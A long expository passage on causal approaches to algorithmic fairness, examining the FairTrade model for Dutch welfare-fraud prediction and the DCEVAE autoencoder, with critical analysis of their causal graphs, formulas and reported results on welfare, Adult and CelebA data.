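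Their alternative is a constitutive diagram, which shows the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents it as a possible solution to the problems of causal models and adds that a researcher can reformat a causal diagram into a constitutive one. The diagram helps decide what counts as discrimination, but it includes no equations that an autoencoder could learn.

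In 2024 Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued that the objection also applies to the compromise about perception. Suppose a researcher studies whether prosecutors treat black and white suspects differently by comparing cases with the same criminal record and social class. If seeing a suspect as black already involves beliefs about class, holding class constant removes part of the perception under study. Without ruling out such tests, they conclude that every test for discrimination needs a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state either. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three dominant responses to the problem: rejecting counterfactual causal methods, appealing to perception, and viewing race as a cluster of components.

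On the cluster view, a modeller can accept much of the objection and still use a causal model. The modeller lists the features that make up the category, changes them together, and treats only the remaining features as effects. The list makes the disputed judgement explicit, so critics can challenge it. Because the listed features change together, no one can hold one of them fixed while changing the category.

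Education shows how much depends on that list. Kim and colleagues treat attending a women-only school as an effect of gender. *modeling discrimination*, a draft paper on the same dispute, suggests that the college on a résumé may be part of gender, for example when an applicant attended Barnard, a women's college, rather than Columbia. Both views allow the school to change when gender does, but they differ on whether an auditor can sensibly ask how an employer would treat a man with a degree from Barnard. The draft adds that the problem now affects audits of large language models, and quotes an admission from one such audit that it is hard even to define what it would mean to change a model's perception of race in isolation.

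## An expert-drawn graph for Dutch welfare data

Helwegen, Louizos and Forré (2020) wanted a model that could detect unlawful welfare payments in the Netherlands without discriminating by ethnicity. In *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models*, they had to decide which of a person's recorded features ethnicity affects, and they consulted people who knew the welfare system about the graph. The designers of the Fair Causal VAE and the hospital model didn't face this decision because they put all of a person's recorded features in a single node. The method is called FairTrade, after the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and uses an adapted version of the Causal Effect VAE.

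The project began as Rik Helwegen's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. As van der Sangen reports in *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, a large Dutch municipality had used algorithms to look for welfare fraud in neighbourhoods with many migrants, and dozens of residents had protested. Helwegen asked several organisations to help him test his method, and the City of Amsterdam responded immediately. A first test used about 11,000 profiles from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, and the published experiment uses 94,274.

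### The roles of the variables

The graph starts from ethnicity, A, which has no causes of its own, and ends at unlawful receipt of welfare, Y. Every other variable has one of four roles.

| Role | Direct causes | Variables in the welfare study |
|---|---|---|
| Base variables, B | none in the graph | change in purchasing power, partner's gender |
| Other covariates, X | A, B, Z | age, education, income, other benefits, household type, property value, number of foreign parents |
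| Resolving variables, R | A, B, X, Z | partner with debt, involvement in crime, repeat offending |
| Latent confounder, Z | none in the graph | unrecorded; the encoder infers it |

All of these variables, and A itself, also have an arrow to Y.

A *resolving variable* is a descendant of the sensitive attribute whose influence on the outcome the modeller may accept as fair. In the Berkeley admissions case, department is a resolving variable if one accepts the choice of department as a legitimate explanation for the gap between men and women. Helwegen and colleagues place resolving variables between the other covariates and the outcome because they are often closely related to the outcome. The latent confounder represents unrecorded background factors that affect several features at once, excluding anything that depends on ethnicity, which A already covers.

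A modeller who is unsure about a feature can put it in X. Helwegen and colleagues reason that an unnecessary arrow from A makes the model less efficient, but a missing arrow means the model treats an effect of ethnicity as independent of ethnicity.

Some of the assignments are questionable, such as treating crime involvement as a resolving variable, which allows ethnicity to affect the prediction through a person's criminal record. Helwegen and Braaksma (2020) warn in *Fair algorithms in context*, a companion paper for non-specialists, of the same distortion that Madras and colleagues describe in arrest records. If a sensitive group is over-represented in heavily policed neighbourhoods, a modeller who accepts the criminal record as fair also accepts the effects of selective policing.

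The study defines ethnicity by where a person and their parents were born, so the number of foreign parents is closer to a part of that definition than to an effect of ethnicity. This is the problem that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe. The published list also includes the partner's gender among both the base variables and the other covariates. That feature shows whether a person has a registered partner, which could well vary with ethnicity.

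### What the experts contributed

Helwegen and colleagues based the graph on published research, an analysis of the process, and conversations with experts, including social researchers, people who process data for welfare applications, and law enforcers. Helwegen and Braaksma add that they interviewed experienced social researchers at Statistics Netherlands and the City of Amsterdam.

The literature suggested that ethnicity might affect many of the recorded features, directly or indirectly, which fits a graph that puts most of them in X. Helwegen and colleagues report only one specific finding from the interviews, that identity fraud could lead to debate about the resolving variables. They do not say how many people they interviewed, whether the experts disagreed, or which arrows changed as a result. The experts informed the graph, but there is no record that they endorsed it, and Helwegen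 and colleagues state that they assigned the roles for research purposes and that these do not reflect the opinions of any party involved.

Helwegen and colleagues try to keep facts and values apart. They want the graph to be as objective as possible, without political interference, and recommend a diverse team. Helwegen and Braaksma suggest that a democratically chosen person or body, such as a city councillor, decide which paths are unfair, because developers may want to keep sensitive information that makes a model more accurate. But the graph puts education in the same node as income and household type, so the councillor cannot accept the influence of education while rejecting that of income.

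### Why age changed places

Helwegen and colleagues grouped age with the other covariates because a base variable must be statistically independent of A, and age was not independent of A in the data. They had first made age a base variable, which seems natural, since ethnicity does not determine when a person is born.

Age and ethnicity could be correlated without an arrow between them. People from a particular region may have immigrated mostly in certain decades, which would give the groups different age profiles. The sample also consists of people who received welfare, and if both age and ethnicity affect who receives it, selection alone could make them correlate. The graph has no role for a feature that correlates with ethnicity without being an effect of it, so age had to go in X.

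Treating age as a descendant of A means that a predictor barred from using descendants of A cannot use age, although the lemma of Kusner and colleagues allows true non-descendants. It also means that when the analyst switches a person's ethnicity, the decoder may change the person's age too, as in the hospital model with its arrow from race to age. However, removing age prevents it from serving as a proxy for ethnicity.

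This is the only data-driven change to the graph that Helwegen and colleagues report. Their method uses data only to check the independences that the graph implies. Such a check can disqualify a base variable, but it cannot show that income is an effect of ethnicity or that a criminal record is a legitimate reason for suspicion.

### From the graph to a fair predictor

FairTrade has three steps:

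1. Draw the causal graph.
2. Fit an autoencoder whose networks follow the graph.
3. Train a separate predictor of Y that receives only permitted inputs.

Helwegen and colleagues complete each step before starting the next. They worry that a network trained to fit the data and satisfy a fairness constraint at the same time could exaggerate the effect of an allowed path to make up for a forbidden one.

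In the second step, training maximises this lower bound, summed over all people:

E[log p(x | a, b, z) + log p(r | a, b, x, z) + log p(y | a, b, x, r, z) + log p(z) − log q(z | a, b, x, r)]

This is the ELBO with separate reconstruction terms for x, r and y. The network for each of these variables receives exactly that variable's direct causes in the graph. The last two terms are the KL term written out. Ethnicity and the base variables have no reconstruction terms because the model takes them as given. The encoder does not receive y, so it can also process a person whose outcome is unknown.

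Helwegen and colleagues left an independence penalty out of the bound to avoid interfering with the causal estimates, which is also why they kept the steps separate. They checked the independence of z and ethnicity by eye, using t-SNE to project the high-dimensional points onto two dimensions. The two ethnic groups were distinguishable early in training and overlapped later. This is weak evidence of independence, because a classifier might still recover ethnicity from values of z that overlap in the projection.

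### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness blocks every path from ethnicity to the prediction. *Path-specific counterfactual fairness* blocks only a chosen set of unfair ones. Four directed paths lead from A to Y in the welfare graph:

- A → Y
- A → X → Y
- A → R → Y
- A → X → R → Y

To measure the effect of one path, an analyst changes ethnicity from a baseline a′ to a along that path and keeps a′ everywhere else. For A → R → Y, the effect is

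E[Y(a′, Z, B, X(a′), R(a, X(a′)))] − E[Y(a′, Z, B, X(a′), R(a′, X(a′)))]

In both terms, the covariates X and the direct arrow into Y use the baseline ethnicity, so only the resolving variables respond to the change in ethnicity. A prediction is fair with respect to a set of paths if the effect along those paths does not influence it.

The data can't determine the effects of some sets of paths. In this graph, an analyst must judge A → X → Y and A → X → R → Y together, as both fair or both unfair. Suppose someone considers education's direct influence on the prediction unfair but its influence through a criminal record fair. Separating the two would require using a person's education under one ethnicity in the equation for Y and the same person's education under another ethnicity in the equation for R. Researchers call X a *recanting witness* because it would need a different value in each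 equation for the same person.

More data would not help, as a small example shows. Let Y = X × R, and let R copy X. Suppose X averages 1 under a′ and 2 under a, with a standard deviation of 1 under both. In the mixed case, Y = X(a) × X(a′), which averages 2 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two values of X. As in the test-score example, ρ is not identifiable, so any average from 1 to 3 is consistent with the data. If both paths use the same ethnicity, the average does not depend on ρ.

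If only A → R → Y is fair, the predictor receives Z, B and an altered version of the resolving variables:

R* = R(Z, B, A, X(Z, B, a′))

The decoder first generates the covariates the person would have with the baseline ethnicity. It then generates the resolving variables from these covariates and the person's real ethnicity. This blocks the path A → X → R → Y and keeps A → R → Y open.

Helwegen and colleagues tested input restriction on the semi-simulated infant-health data that Madras and colleagues had used. When they removed A from the predictor's inputs, the predictions for the two groups overlapped but still had two separate peaks caused by the medical treatment. When they also removed the treatment, the peaks merged. Restricting the inputs therefore had the intended effect on data from a known simulation.

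### The welfare data

The 94,274 profiles describe people who were receiving welfare or had been convicted of receiving it unlawfully. Helwegen and colleagues balanced the sample evenly between the two classes. Each profile has 78 entries compiled from government records.

Ethnicity has two values, western and non-western. Immigrants are classified by their own country of birth. Their children are classified by the mother's country of birth, or by the father's if the mother was born in the Netherlands. Turkey, Suriname and Morocco count as non-western, while Indonesia and Japan count as western. Helwegen and colleagues acknowledge that this binary does not capture the full meaning of ethnicity. The binary also makes the counterfactual vague, since "had this person been non-western" could mean a Turkish, Surinamese or Chinese background.

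The outcome is 1 for anyone who received a claim from a municipality to repay unlawful welfare, and 0 for everyone else, including people who broke the rules undetected. The covariates all come from before January 2015 and the convictions from after it, because a conviction stops a person's payments and lowers their income.

The label records detected unlawful receipt, so it also depends on whom municipalities investigated. If they checked people with a non-western background more often, more of those people would be labelled 1 for the same behaviour. Removing ethnicity from the inputs can reduce this bias in the predictions, but the label still doesn't measure unlawful receipt itself, and the reported accuracy only measures how well the model predicts the label.

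### What the results show

The table gives averages and standard deviations. The parity score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two ethnic groups' rates of positive predictions, so a score of 1 means equal rates. Helwegen and colleagues give no parity scores for the ordinary models.

| Model or inputs | Paths from A that remain open | Accuracy | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | none | 0.547 ± 0.005 | 0.981 ± 0.008 |
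| Z, B | none | 0.586 ± 0.005 | 0.977 ± 0.008 |
| Z, B, R* | A → R → Y | 0.584 ± 0.005 | 0.978 ± 0.008 |
| Z, B, R, X | all except A → Y | 0.668 ± 0.006 | 0.964 ± 0.011 |
| Z, B, R, X, A | all | 0.668 ± 0.006 | 0.949 ± 0.012 |
| Ordinary neural network | all | 0.691 ± 0.007 | – |
| Random forest | all | 0.683 ± 0.003 | – |
| Logistic regression | all | 0.690 ± 0.004 | – |

In a balanced sample, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The ordinary neural network improves on that by 19.1 percentage points and the latent variable alone by 4.7, about a quarter as much. Adding the base variables raises the improvement to 8.6 points. Counterfactual fairness therefore reduces predictive performance much more here than in the law-school model, where the error rose by about 6%.

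Opening the path through the resolving variables barely changed accuracy (0.584 against 0.586), because the decoder computes R* from Z, B and ethnicity. R* can therefore add only information about ethnicity to a predictor that already has Z and B. A person's actual criminal record affects the prediction only as far as the encoder has stored it in Z, so exempting that path would not achieve a policymaker's aim of using people's real records.

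The parity scores vary little. The rates of positive predictions differ between the groups by 5.1 percentage points with all inputs and by 1.9 with Z alone. Deleting the ethnicity column achieves nearly half of this reduction, bringing the difference to 3.6 points without lowering accuracy. Restricting the inputs to Z and B reduces the difference by only another 1.3 points but lowers accuracy by 8.2 points. With standard deviations of around one point, differences this small are uncertain.

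A weak predictor also tends to score well on parity. A coin flip would score perfectly because it flags both groups equally often. The rise in the parity score as accuracy falls could therefore come partly from losing useful information rather than from treating ethnicity better. Parity is also the wrong target for the version with R*, since Helwegen and colleagues note that a fair model need not score 1 if a fair path connects ethnicity to the outcome.

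The goal was to measure whether the unfair paths still affect each person's prediction. That would require knowing what the same person's records would have looked like with another ethnicity, which nobody can observe. The versions that use Z alone or Z with B therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness only if the graph is correct and Z is independent of ethnicity. The experiment shows only that restricting the inputs made the groups' prediction rates somewhat more equal and the predictions considerably less accurate.

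### Auditing a model with generated pairs

Helwegen and colleagues also propose using the autoencoder to audit someone else's model without looking inside it. The encoder infers z for each person, and the decoder generates two versions of the person's profile, one with the real ethnicity and one with the other. The auditor gives both to the model and compares its predictions. If only some paths are unfair, the auditor can let the two versions differ only along those paths. Because the decoder generates both profiles, the auditor does not mistake the difference between a real record and a generated one for an effect of ethnicity.

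Helwegen and colleagues tested the audit on simulated data with one latent variable and three covariates, two of which depended on A. A higher score meant that predictions changed more when A changed. Logistic regression scored 0.71, a version that held A constant scored 0.45, and a random forest scored 0.92. As the researchers expected, holding A constant lowered the regression's score, but not to zero, presumably because the two affected covariates still carry information about A.

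On the welfare data, the audit failed a preliminary check. The audited models were right 67% of the time on real profiles. On profiles that the autoencoder had reconstructed without changing ethnicity, logistic regression was right 57% of the time and the random forest 54%, not much better than guessing. Helwegen and colleagues judged the drop too large for any fairness scores to be meaningful, so they did not interpret them. The failure also casts doubt on R*, which comes from the same kind of decoder.

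Two Dutch cities have since halted their own welfare-fraud models. Rotterdam put its model, in use since 2017, on hold in mid-2021, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam developed Smart Check, which used 15 features to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tried to remove bias by reweighting the training data, without a causal graph, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Before reweighting, the model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. Reweighting closed most of the gap, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It was also hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city shelved it that November,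 and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists it as out of use. Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling in June 2026 (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*). In October, the social affairs minister asked for an investigation into reports that the benefits agency UWV fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*).

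### Graphs from published studies and from a court case

Statistics Netherlands later applied the same kind of model to schools, using a graph based on the literature alone, without interviewing experts. Pijpers and Boeters (2023), in *The role of causal modelling in official statistics*, studied how Dutch pupils enter different levels of secondary school at about age 12. They collected 18 studies of inequality in this process and drew a graph that cites the studies behind each arrow. They then simplified the graph to make the analysis manageable, leaving out factors such as school quality, neighbourhood and motivation. They warn against using the reduced graph to judge the fairness of Dutch schools.

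With data on 297,035 pupils, they predicted each pupil's school level three years later and counted a prediction as correct if the true level was among the model's top two. Predictions based only on a latent variable meant to represent intelligence were 65.0% accurate, compared with 84.9% for a model with all inputs, including ethnicity. Unlike FairTrade's encoder, theirs does not receive ethnicity, although in their graph ethnicity affects language level, test results and teachers' advice. The encoder cannot correct for those effects, so some of them may end up in the "intelligence" variable.

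*Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm* (Piccininni, 2022) bases its graph on evidence from a lawsuit. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the platform's algorithm discriminated against riders who went on strike. The algorithm ranked riders partly by how reliably they turned up for booked sessions, and higher-ranked riders could book future work earlier. One rider testified that the top group could book up to 40 hours, while the lowest group could book only one or two.

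Piccininni draws the graph A → X → S, where A is striking or another legitimate absence, X is turning up for work, and S is the score. The arrow from A to X follows from the definition of a strike, and documents and witness statements before the court supported the arrow from X to S. The company never disclosed how the algorithm worked, but drawing the graph did not require those details, because any score that drops after an absence is a descendant of A.

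The company replied that the algorithm treated all absences the same, whatever the reason. In effect, it wanted attendance to count as a resolving variable. The court rejected this argument because a rider cannot strike and turn up for work at the same time. Piccininni concludes that the court's reasoning matches counterfactual fairness, but acknowledges that the graph is simplified and relies on a personal reading of the ruling.

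In the rider case, the court had to establish only that the arrows in the graph existed, and the company could dispute them. FairTrade must also estimate how strongly ethnicity affects dozens of features, and the welfare recipients whose records it used had no comparable chance to challenge its graph.

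## Two latent variables, for features the attribute causes and features it does not

Age did not fit FairTrade's graph, because it correlated with ethnicity without being an effect of it. The Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder (DCEVAE), which Kim and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, can handle such features. It uses the causal graph only to sort the recorded features into descendants of the sensitive attribute, x_d, and non-descendants, x_r. Each set has its own latent variable, u_d for x_d and u_r for x_r. Kim and colleagues claim that the model can therefore estimate causal effects without a complete causal graph.

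### Which latent variable must be independent of the attribute

The latent variable behind the descendant features must be *independent* of the attribute A, although the features themselves depend on A. The latent variable for the non-descendant features may be *correlated* with A, even though A does not cause those features.

Only the descendants' decoder receives A as a separate input. In the test-score equation X = 50 + 10A + K, the score depends on A but ability K does not, and u_d corresponds to K. If u_d also stored the ten points that come from A, those points would remain when an analyst flipped A, as happens in CEVAE. The non-descendants' decoder receives only u_r, so if the women in a dataset are older than the men, u_r has to encode that difference.

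The program infers u_d and u_r from the record of the woman who went to a women-only school, then switches the attribute to male. The same u_d can now produce a different school, while her birth year stays as recorded.

An example with invented dates illustrates Kim and colleagues' objection to the hospital model's penalty, which pushes a single latent variable to be independent of gender. Suppose the women in the data were born in 1950 on average, the men in 1955, and this woman in 1948. The model could store her birth year as "two years before the average for this gender". After the switch to male, its decoder would return 1953, making her five years younger even though gender does not affect birth year. In DCEVAE, u_r can store 1948 itself.

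### The networks and the bound

The decoder splits the joint distribution into five factors:

p(u_r, u_d, x_r, x_d, y | a) = p(x_r | u_r) p(x_d | a, u_d) p(y | a, u_d, u_r) p(u_r) p(u_d)

The outcome y, such as a high income, depends on the attribute and on both latent variables. The encoder has two parts, and each sees only its own set of features:

q(u_d, u_r | a, x_d, x_r, y) = q(u_d | a, x_d, y) q(u_r | a, x_r, y)

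Each part returns a normal distribution. Training maximises this lower bound on log p(x_d, x_r, y | a), where E averages over values of u_d and u_r drawn from the encoder:

E[log p(y | a, u_d, u_r) + log p(x_d | a, u_d) + log p(x_r | u_r)] − KL(q(u_d | a, x_d, y) ‖ p(u_d)) − KL(q(u_r | a, x_r, y) ‖ p(u_r))

The paper prints a plus sign before both KL terms, presumably by mistake. A KL divergence is never negative, so adding it could push the expression above the log-probability for which it should be a lower bound. Maximising the expression would also drive the encoder away from the prior instead of keeping it close.

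Kim and colleagues are also inconsistent about u_r, which they allow to correlate with A but give the same standard normal prior for everyone. Taken literally, the decoder therefore implies that birth year and gender are independent. The encoder can still learn the correlation from the data, but the KL term penalizes this. A prior that varied with the attribute, p(u_r | a), would remove the inconsistency.

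### The independence penalty and the fairness term

To keep u_d free of the attribute, DCEVAE adds an independence penalty based on total correlation:

L_TC = KL(q(a, u_r, u_d) ‖ q(a, u_r) q(u_d))

The penalty is zero when u_d is independent of the pair (a, u_r). It does not constrain the relation between a and u_r, because the two appear jointly on both sides of the formula.

Kim and colleagues estimate this divergence with the discriminator method of Kim and Mnih. A discriminator network D receives triples (a, u_d, u_r). In the real triples, all three values come from the same person. In the shuffled ones, a and u_r come from one person and u_d from another. D returns the probability that a triple is real, and the estimate is

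L_TC ≈ E[log(D / (1 − D))], averaged over real triples

If D cannot distinguish the two kinds of triple, it returns 0.5 and the estimate is log 1 = 0. If D returns 0.8 for the real triples, the estimate is log 4, about 1.39. The autoencoder minimises β_tc times L_TC minus the bound, while D learns to distinguish the two kinds.

Kim and colleagues also analyse a linear version of the model. They show that as the weight on the penalty grows to infinity, the covariance matrix of the latent variables separates into one block for u_r and one for u_d, but the terms that reflect how well the model reconstructs the data vanish from their formula. This separation means that u_r and u_d are uncorrelated, but it does not guarantee that either contains the right information.

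All of this only estimates the effect of A. To remove the effect, Kim and colleagues add a fairness term with weight β_f:

L_f = E[‖p(y | a, u_d, u_r) − p(y | ¬a, u_d, u_r)‖₂], where ¬a is the other value of the attribute

If the decoder gives a woman a 20% chance of a high income, and a 30% chance when her sex is flipped but her latent values stay the same, the term penalises the ten-point difference. It does not require men and women to have equal average predictions. Age can still affect the prediction through u_r, even if the men are older. This fits Kusner and colleagues' lemma that a fair predictor may use non-descendants of the protected attribute.

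After training, the decoder generates records under both values of the attribute. Kim and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on these records, then apply it to real people's unmodified features.

### Results on the Adult data

In the Adult dataset, gender is the sensitive attribute. Race, age and native country are the non-descendants, and every other feature is a descendant. Kim and colleagues first trained the model without the fairness term and measured two quantities. The *total effect* is the change in the probability of a high income when an intervention switches everyone from female to male. The *counterfactual effect* is the same change within each of four groups, formed by splitting the data by race and native country.

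The table compares DCEVAE with the two earlier autoencoders, with a standard conditional autoencoder (CVAE), and with CausalGAN, a generative model that needs a full causal graph. The χ² distance measures how far the generated data are from the real data. The accuracy is for a logistic regression trained on the generated data and tested on the real data.

| Model | Total effect | Error in counterfactual effects | χ² distance (×10⁻²) | Accuracy |
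|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.1936 | – | 0 | 0.8158 |
| DCEVAE | 0.1831 ± 0.0011 | 0.0923 ± 0.0071 | 0.27 | 0.8095 |
| mCEVAE (hospital model) | 0.1480 ± 0.0160 | 0.1790 ± 0.1190 | 0.26 | 0.7877 |
| CEVAE | 0.0954 ± 0.0036 | 0.3399 ± 0.1664 | 0.18 | 0.7909 |
| CVAE | 0.1510 ± 0.0279 | 0.1524 ± 0.0618 | 0.25 | 0.7945 |
| CausalGAN, full graph | 0.1959 ± 0.0140 | 0.1374 ± 0.0267 | 4.20 | 0.7805 |
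| CausalGAN, DCEVAE's graph | 0.2432 ± 0.0163 | 0.2689 ± 0.0663 | 4.65 | 0.7994 |

Among the autoencoders, DCEVAE is the most accurate on both measures of effect. CEVAE generates data that most resemble the real records, but its effect estimates are the worst, so resemblance is a poor guide to causal accuracy.

The paper's formula defines the error column as an average over the four groups, but the figures match a sum. DCEVAE's average estimates miss the four reference values by 0.0086, 0.0308, 0.0380 and 0.0145, which add up to 0.0919, or about 2.3 percentage points per group. The hospital model's average estimates are closer than DCEVAE's in two of the four groups. A crude guess that assigns the overall effect of 0.1936 to every group would have a summed error of 0.155, which is lower than the errors of the hospital model and CEVAE but clearly higher than DCEVAE's.

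### The reference value is the raw income gap

The "true" effect of 0.1936 is the difference between the shares of men and women with high incomes. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, assume that the protected attribute has no causes in the graph and show that its total effect then equals the difference between the groups' rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women in Adult have a high income, a gap of 0.195.

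The small remaining difference seems to come from duplicated records. *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same total effect of 0.1936 and the same four group effects as Kim and colleagues. Its version of Adult has 65,123 records, although the dataset contains only 48,842. The extra 16,281 records match the size of the test set listed in *uci census codebook*, a codebook for the data. Counting the test records twice gives 13,174 high earners among 43,510 men (0.3028) and 2,359 among 21,613 women (0.1091), a gap of 0.1936 when computed from the unrounded rates.

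A model can therefore score well on the total effect by reproducing how income varies with sex, even if the features are sorted incorrectly. The group effects are not much harder to reproduce. If sex has no causes and does not affect race or native country, they are the raw income gaps between men and women within the four groups.

The raw gap is also the wrong target under DCEVAE's own graph, which allows u_r to correlate with sex and influence income. If the men in the data are older than the women and older people earn more, part of the gap comes from age, and the effect of sex is smaller than 0.1936. DCEVAE's lower figure of 0.1831 could be an estimation error or a correct adjustment for age, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

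The experiment also does not check individual counterfactuals. The definition by Kusner and colleagues conditions on a person's whole record, whereas these effects condition only on race and native country. A model could match all four effects and still generate the wrong occupation or marital status for a particular woman after changing her sex.

### Rival models with an incomplete graph

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) introduces a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial records and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. CausalGAN's generator has a small network for each variable. Each network receives its own random noise and the outputs of the networks for that variable's direct causes, so the connections between networks match the causal graph.

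Xu and colleagues extended this design to fairness in CFGAN. One generator imitates the real data, and another produces data under interventions on sex. The two share their noise and parameters. One discriminator compares the imitation with the real data, while another predicts from the generated incomes whether the intervention set sex to male or female. The generators are trained to make that prediction impossible, in order to remove the effect of sex on income. On the Adult dataset, CFGAN reduced the total effect from 0.1936 to 0.0102, and the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on its data fell only from 0.8170 to 0.8120.

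Kim and colleagues gave CausalGAN and CFGAN the graph that DCEVAE uses, which only separates the features the attribute causes from those it does not. CausalGAN's total effect rose from 0.1959 to 0.2432, and its error in the group effects almost doubled. They report that CFGAN's accuracy fell and that the effects of sex, which it should remove, were high. With the fairness term, DCEVAE had accuracy and effects comparable to those of CFGAN with the full graph.

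This shows that the two GANs depend on a detailed graph, but the comparison is not entirely fair. For CausalGAN, Kocaoglu and colleagues assume that no hidden variable influences more than one recorded variable, but in DCEVAE's graph u_d influences both the descendant features and income. When the true graph is unknown, they recommend a denser one that is consistent with the independences in the data. They warn that if the graph's edges conflict with the true graph, the model can still reproduce the ordinary data but will give different results under interventions. Kim and colleagues did not report a test with a denser graph.

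CausalGAN's results also vary between papers. With a full graph for Adult, Xu and colleagues obtained a total effect of 0.1721, and Kim and colleagues obtained 0.1959. The difference of 0.024 is more than twice the distance between DCEVAE's estimate and the raw gap.

An autoencoder does have an advantage over these GANs whatever the graph, because its encoder can infer a particular person's latent values. The GANs have no encoder, so Xu and colleagues study one group by generating many records and keeping those with the right race and native country. This works for two yes-or-no features, but generated records would rarely match a person's full record.

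### What the fairness comparison measures

On Adult, the recorded non-descendants of sex are nearly useless for predicting income. Xu and colleagues tested a classifier that used only these features, and classifiers trained on its decisions had an accuracy of 0.7615. This equals the share of low earners in the version with 65,123 records, so the first classifier evidently predicted a low income for everyone. Its counterfactual effects were all zero, as they are for any constant prediction. The useful range of accuracy on Adult therefore runs only from 0.7615 to about 0.82.

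DCEVAE's fairness results describe the data it generates, not the decisions of a classifier later applied to real records. The two can differ considerably. In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested an older method that repairs training data. The effect of sex on income through marital status was 0.050 in the repaired data, which was their limit for discrimination, but 0.167 in the predictions of a classifier trained on those data. DCEVAE repairs data differently, but its classifier also receives unrepaired features, so an auditor would need to measure the effect of sex on the final predictions.

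### Adding a moustache

Kim and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels such as "male", "young", "bald" and "mustache", for a test whose results anyone can judge. The moustache stands in for the sensitive attribute A, and the image is the outcome y. In the causal graph, being male is a cause of having a moustache, so "male" is a non-descendant of "mustache". Adding a moustache to a woman's face should therefore produce a woman with a moustache.

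A model that relies on correlation will tend to produce a man, because nearly everyone with a moustache in the data is male. Kocaoglu and colleagues had used the same example to distinguish selecting people who have moustaches from intervening to add one. The direction of the causal arrow matters, because changing a man into a woman *should* remove his moustache.

In Kim and colleagues' examples, DCEVAE added moustaches to women's faces and kept them female, while the conditional autoencoder turned them into men. CEVAE's images were blurry. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its separate decoder for faces with moustaches, which was trained on few images of women. The hospital model, which forces the latent variables of people with and without moustaches to overlap, failed on women's faces.

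Kim and colleagues also ran classifiers on the generated images. DCEVAE's counterfactual images preserved the sex shown in the model's own reconstruction of the same face in 93.9% of cases, against 89.0% for CEVAE, 85.8% for the conditional autoencoder and 84.7% for the hospital model. DCEVAE's lead was much smaller when they compared the counterfactuals with the original photographs (78.9% against 77.0% for CEVAE), so much of the error comes from reconstructing the face.

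However, the classifier found the intended moustache value in only about half of the images, for DCEVAE and the other autoencoders alike. Leaving the person's sex unchanged is easier for a model that often fails to add a moustache. The face-matching scores, 0.98 for DCEVAE and 0.75 for CEVAE, have the same weakness, because a model that changed nothing would score highest.

A related experiment on smiling tests the other half of the design, the features that the attribute causes. When a person starts to smile, the mouth should open slightly and the eyes should narrow, because both are effects of smiling in the graph. Hair colour should stay the same. In the example Kim and colleagues show, DCEVAE opens the mouth, but CEVAE does not.

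### How much causal knowledge the sorting requires

DCEVAE requires far less expert knowledge than a complete graph does. In the 11-variable version of Adult that Xu and colleagues use, a complete graph requires 55 decisions, one for each pair of variables. Sorting the features for DCEVAE requires nine, one for each feature other than sex and income. The expert does not need to know whether education affects occupation or the reverse, because both are descendants of sex.

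But each of the nine decisions is a causal claim, and the data cannot settle most of them. Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to learn their graph for Adult from the data, but they first sorted the variables into three tiers by hand: sex, age, race and native country in the first, education and marital status in the second, and everything else in the third. Apart from sex itself, the first tier contains exactly the features that Kim and colleagues classify as non-descendants, so even the automated method started from much the same human judgement.

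DCEVAE treats marital status as an effect of sex, which is debatable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that sex has an effect of 0.175 on income through marital status, compared with a total effect of 0.1936. But every legal marriage in the United States in 1994 joined a man and a woman, so sex can hardly have had a large average effect on whether people were married. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* notes that only 33.2% of the records in Adult belong to women, so the correlation between sex and marriage may come partly from who entered the dataset. If so, marital status belongs at least partly among the non-descendants, and putting it in the wrong group changes the counterfactual.

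Using two latent variables adds assumptions beyond the sorting of features. The decoder makes the descendant features depend only on a and u_d, and the penalty makes u_d independent of u_r. Together these imply that, among women, age is unrelated to education or marital status. But older people are more likely to have married, so u_d would have to store information about age to reconstruct marital status accurately, which the penalty discourages. With three non-descendants and six descendants, the model excludes 18 arrows that a complete graph could include. It also assumes that no hidden confounder links sex to the descendant features.

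### What the identification proof leaves open

In the preprint, Kim and colleagues support their claim with a proposition: if the model recovers the joint distribution p(u_d, u_r, a, x_d, x_r, y), it also recovers the counterfactual effect. The proof rests on this equation:

p(y | x_d, x_r, do(a = 1)) = ∫∫ p(y | x_d, x_r, a = 1, u_d, u_r) p(u_d, u_r | x_d, x_r, a = 1) du_d du_r

The right-hand side infers the latent variables as if the person had always had a = 1. For the person with A = 0 and a test score of 55, ability is K = 5. The equation would instead infer K from a score of 55 and A = 1, which gives −5. It therefore describes other people who scored 55, not what this person would have scored. DCEVAE's actual procedure infers u_d and u_r from the real attribute and flips it only afterwards. The matching formula is

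p(y(a←1) | x_d, x_r, a = 0) = ∫∫ p(y | a = 1, u_d, u_r) p(u_d, u_r | x_d, x_r, a = 0) du_d du_r

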